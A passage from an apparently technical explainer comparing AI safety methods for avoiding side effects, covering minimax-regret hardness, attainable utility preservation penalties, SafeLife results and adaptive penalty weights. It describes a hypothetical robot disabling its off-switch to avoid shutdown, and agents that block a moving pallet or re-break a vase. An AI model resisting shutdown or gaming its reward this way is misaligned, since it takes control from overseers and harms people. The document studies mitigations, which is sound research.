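A more recent hardness proof, in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, covers a different setting, in which the agent must choose one policy for a finite list of Markov decision processes, without randomising or remembering past states. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds (for example, "x is true" or "y is false").

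The proof represents each variable as a state with two actions, one for true and one for false, and each clause as a decision process. In a clause's process, the agent earns a reward as soon as one of its choices satisfies the clause, and otherwise moves on to the next variable. A policy has zero regret in every process exactly when its choices satisfy every clause. An efficient way to minimise the maximum regret would therefore also be an efficient way to decide whether all the clauses can be satisfied together.

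The processes in this proof all have the same reward and differ in where the actions lead. In Rob's case the reward varies, but his moves have the same effects whatever lava is worth. His policy therefore has a single table of visits $u$, and its return under every sampled reward is linear in $u$. When the effects of actions differ, each process has its own table, and requiring all the tables to come from one policy is a nonlinear constraint.

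| Criterion | What is uncertain | Policies | What the planner has to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | Reward | Any | NP-hard in general |
| Minimax regret | Reward, from a finite list | Randomised | One planning problem per reward, then a linear program |
| Minimax regret | Reward, within linear bounds | Randomised | Repeated linear and integer programs |
| Minimax regret | Effects of actions, from a finite list | Deterministic, no memory | NP-hard |

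NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many practical instances are easier. The same 2026 paper presents an exact algorithm and tests it on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem. In a maintenance task with 501 states and 18 versions that differ only in costs, the algorithm found a provably optimal policy in nine seconds. In a frozen-lake task with only 64 states and five versions that differ in where the holes are, it ran out of time.

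### Computing a penalty

The penalty in attainable utility preservation measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer provides a set of auxiliary rewards, which may be random. For each auxiliary reward $R_i$, the agent learns a function $Q_i(s,a)$, the best return it could still get on $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the 2019 version by Turner and colleagues, the agent then maximises

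$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing.

The main computation is learning one Q-function for each auxiliary reward, plus one for the task. The 2019 experiments used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, on very small grids. Five were enough in a test where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner. The agent learns all the functions from the same steps, so 30 auxiliary rewards require 31 updates per step but not 31 times as much experience.

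Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues use, needs a value for every pair of states if the agent computes it naively. That is 10,000 pairs on a 10-by-10 grid and about 13 million on a 60-by-60 grid, compared with 558,000 numbers on the larger grid for 31 tables with five actions per state. Turner and colleagues show that relative reachability is a special case of their own method with one auxiliary reward for every state, which explains the quadratic growth.

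Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step takes little computation, but it misses delayed effects. Suppose a robot will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on permanently is worth 250. If the robot does nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so doing nothing is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is based on this difference of 1, although the real effect is nearly 250. The 2019 agents that avoided this mistake simulated nine steps ahead, which requires a model of the environment and more computation per action.

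### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method on a much larger problem, SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells. Its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, which the agent can disturb by walking past. The game has billions of states, too many for a table, so the agent uses neural networks.

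The researchers use a single auxiliary reward. The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learns to compress each screen to one number, which becomes the auxiliary reward. The agent spends the next million steps learning the Q-function for this reward, and the final 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. The baseline agent trains for the same five million steps on the task alone, using PPO, a standard algorithm.

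A training run took 8 GPU-hours with the penalty and 6 without it, a one-third increase. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with what they would have been without the agent.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells (easy version) | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
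| Create cells while new ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The third task needed an extra million steps. The researchers evaluated all agents on their training environments, eight per task, so the table does not measure how they behave in new environments. In a separate test on the easy task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments but stayed below PPO's.

Using more compute on the penalty by adding auxiliary rewards did not improve it. Results were poor with four or eight auxiliary rewards, which surprised the researchers because adding more had helped in the 2019 grid experiments.

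A penalty that counts how many cells differ from the start of the episode takes much less compute. It added nothing to the 6 GPU-hours, and it led to fewer side effects than the learned penalty on the second and third tasks. When new cells appeared at random, though, the agent usually earned no reward, because the penalty also applied to changes the agent had not caused.

### The cost of choosing the weight

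Using a penalty takes more than the computing time for one run, because the designer has to find a weight $\lambda$ that works. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues raised the weight gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1, because the agent learns to do nothing if the weight is too large too soon. At a final weight of 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

The penalty-term experiments covered four final weights with 15 runs each. At 8 GPU-hours a run, that is 480 GPU-hours for one setting on one task. The settings tuned on the easy task were reused for the other tasks, which avoided repeating the search. Reusing the auxiliary Q-functions could also save time, because they do not depend on $\lambda$.

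The weight also depends on the scale of the reward. If Alice doubled all the numbers in her proxy, she would have to double $\lambda$ to get the same behaviour. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent then lost everything it could still have earned on the auxiliary rewards, so its total for reaching the goal was $1 - \lambda$, and it never went there when $\lambda$ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does its task. The designer then only has to recognise success at the task, not every possible side effect.

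A different approach adjusts the weight while the agent is running. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. In their method, the penalty can use any numerical scores of an action, not only Q-functions, which removes the cost of learning these. After each action, someone or something observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes by the rule

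$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the loss rate the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\rho = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one action in twenty is harmful.

Overman and Bayati prove that after $T$ steps the average loss is at most

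$$\rho + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight so high that the agent always takes the safe baseline action. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, the agent starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the average can exceed the target by 0.11 after 100 steps and by 0.011 after 1,000. The bound makes no assumption about which situations come up. It does assume a baseline action that never causes harm, and losses that the agent observes exactly, although the method tolerates some noise or delay.

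This rule would not have helped Rob. The weight rises only after a loss, and if the first loss comes from driving into lava, the robot has no later steps in which to be more careful. Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. A designer could start with a weight near $\bar\lambda$ and let it fall, but she would need a rough idea of how high $\bar\lambda$ is.

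### An illustration of the two totals

Suppose every planning problem takes the same amount of compute. Alice's agent considers 1,000 candidate rewards and 100 sampled proxies, so it solves about 1,100 planning problems for inference, which it does only once. With the per-step minimum, it then solves one more in each new environment. An agent with a penalty and ten auxiliary rewards does no inference but solves 11 planning problems in each environment. After $n$ environments, Alice's agent has solved about $1{,}100 + n$ problems and the penalty agent $11n$. These totals are equal at 110 environments, when each agent has solved about 1,210 problems.

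The meeting point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the illustration | One-off cost | Per environment, posterior | Per environment, penalty | Totals meet at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 1 | 11 | 110 environments |
| Leave out each candidate's own term | 100 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Use proxies for five training environments | 5,500 | 1 | 11 | 550 |
| 30 auxiliary rewards | 1,100 | 1 | 31 | 37 |
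| One auxiliary reward | 1,100 | 1 | 2 | 1,100 |
| Minimax regret over 100 sampled rewards | 1,100 | 101 | 11 | Never |

The last row also applies to worst-case planning with the log normalising constant as the reference point, because the agent has to compute that constant for each sampled reward on each new map. The other two reference points, the initial state and the training feature counts, take almost no computation.

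The choice of risk measure also matters, because the trajectory-wide minimum and CVaR both require a linear program for each new environment. If that program takes ten times as long as an ordinary planning problem, risk-averse planning matches the penalty's total compute only at 1,100 environments, and if it takes eleven times as long, it never does. The ratio could be well above eleven, since BROIL took two minutes for 3,600 states and ordinary planning on a grid that size usually takes seconds at most. A designer who wants CVaR on many maps may therefore find that the penalty takes less compute regardless of the number of maps.

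The illustration also assumes that the agent must recompute every auxiliary Q-function for each new map. In SafeLife, the researchers used one network for all the environments in a task, and they also trained agents on a new environment in every episode. If such a network works well enough on new maps, most of the penalty's computation also happens only once, and the comparison is between 1,100 planning problems and one longer training run. A network could also speed up the posterior method by predicting each candidate's feature counts instead of planning for each one.

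The measured running times for the two methods come from tasks too different to compare. The 119 seconds for BROIL is the time to solve one linear program on a laptop, excluding inference. The 8 GPU-hours for SafeLife were spent training a neural network from scratch, and the agent would need most of that training even without a penalty. A fair test would run both methods on the same maps and include the time for inference and for tuning the penalty weight.

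### What people have to supply

The posterior approach requires a record of the training environment that the agent can plan in repeatedly. It also requires a set of features, a list of proxies the designer might have written, a value for $\beta$ and a prior that includes rewards under which lava is bad. Some of these take little computation to change later. For example, to include a lava weight of −50 in the prior, the agent adds new candidate rewards and solves one planning problem for each.

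A penalty requires none of this, so someone who takes over a robot without a record of what its first designer had in mind can add one even though they cannot run the inference. They must choose a baseline as well as a weight, and a poor baseline can create new problems. In the 2019 tests, Turner and colleagues compared three baselines. An agent that measured change from the starting state blocked a pallet that was already moving towards a person, because the pallet's movement counted as a change. In another test, an agent was rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. When it measured change from a world in which it had never acted, it saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both mistakes.

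Turner and colleagues point out that some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing. A worst-case planner doesn't need one if it uses the training feature counts as its reference. For the car on the highway, a record of ordinary driving in the training environment may be easier to supply than a safe default action for every moment.
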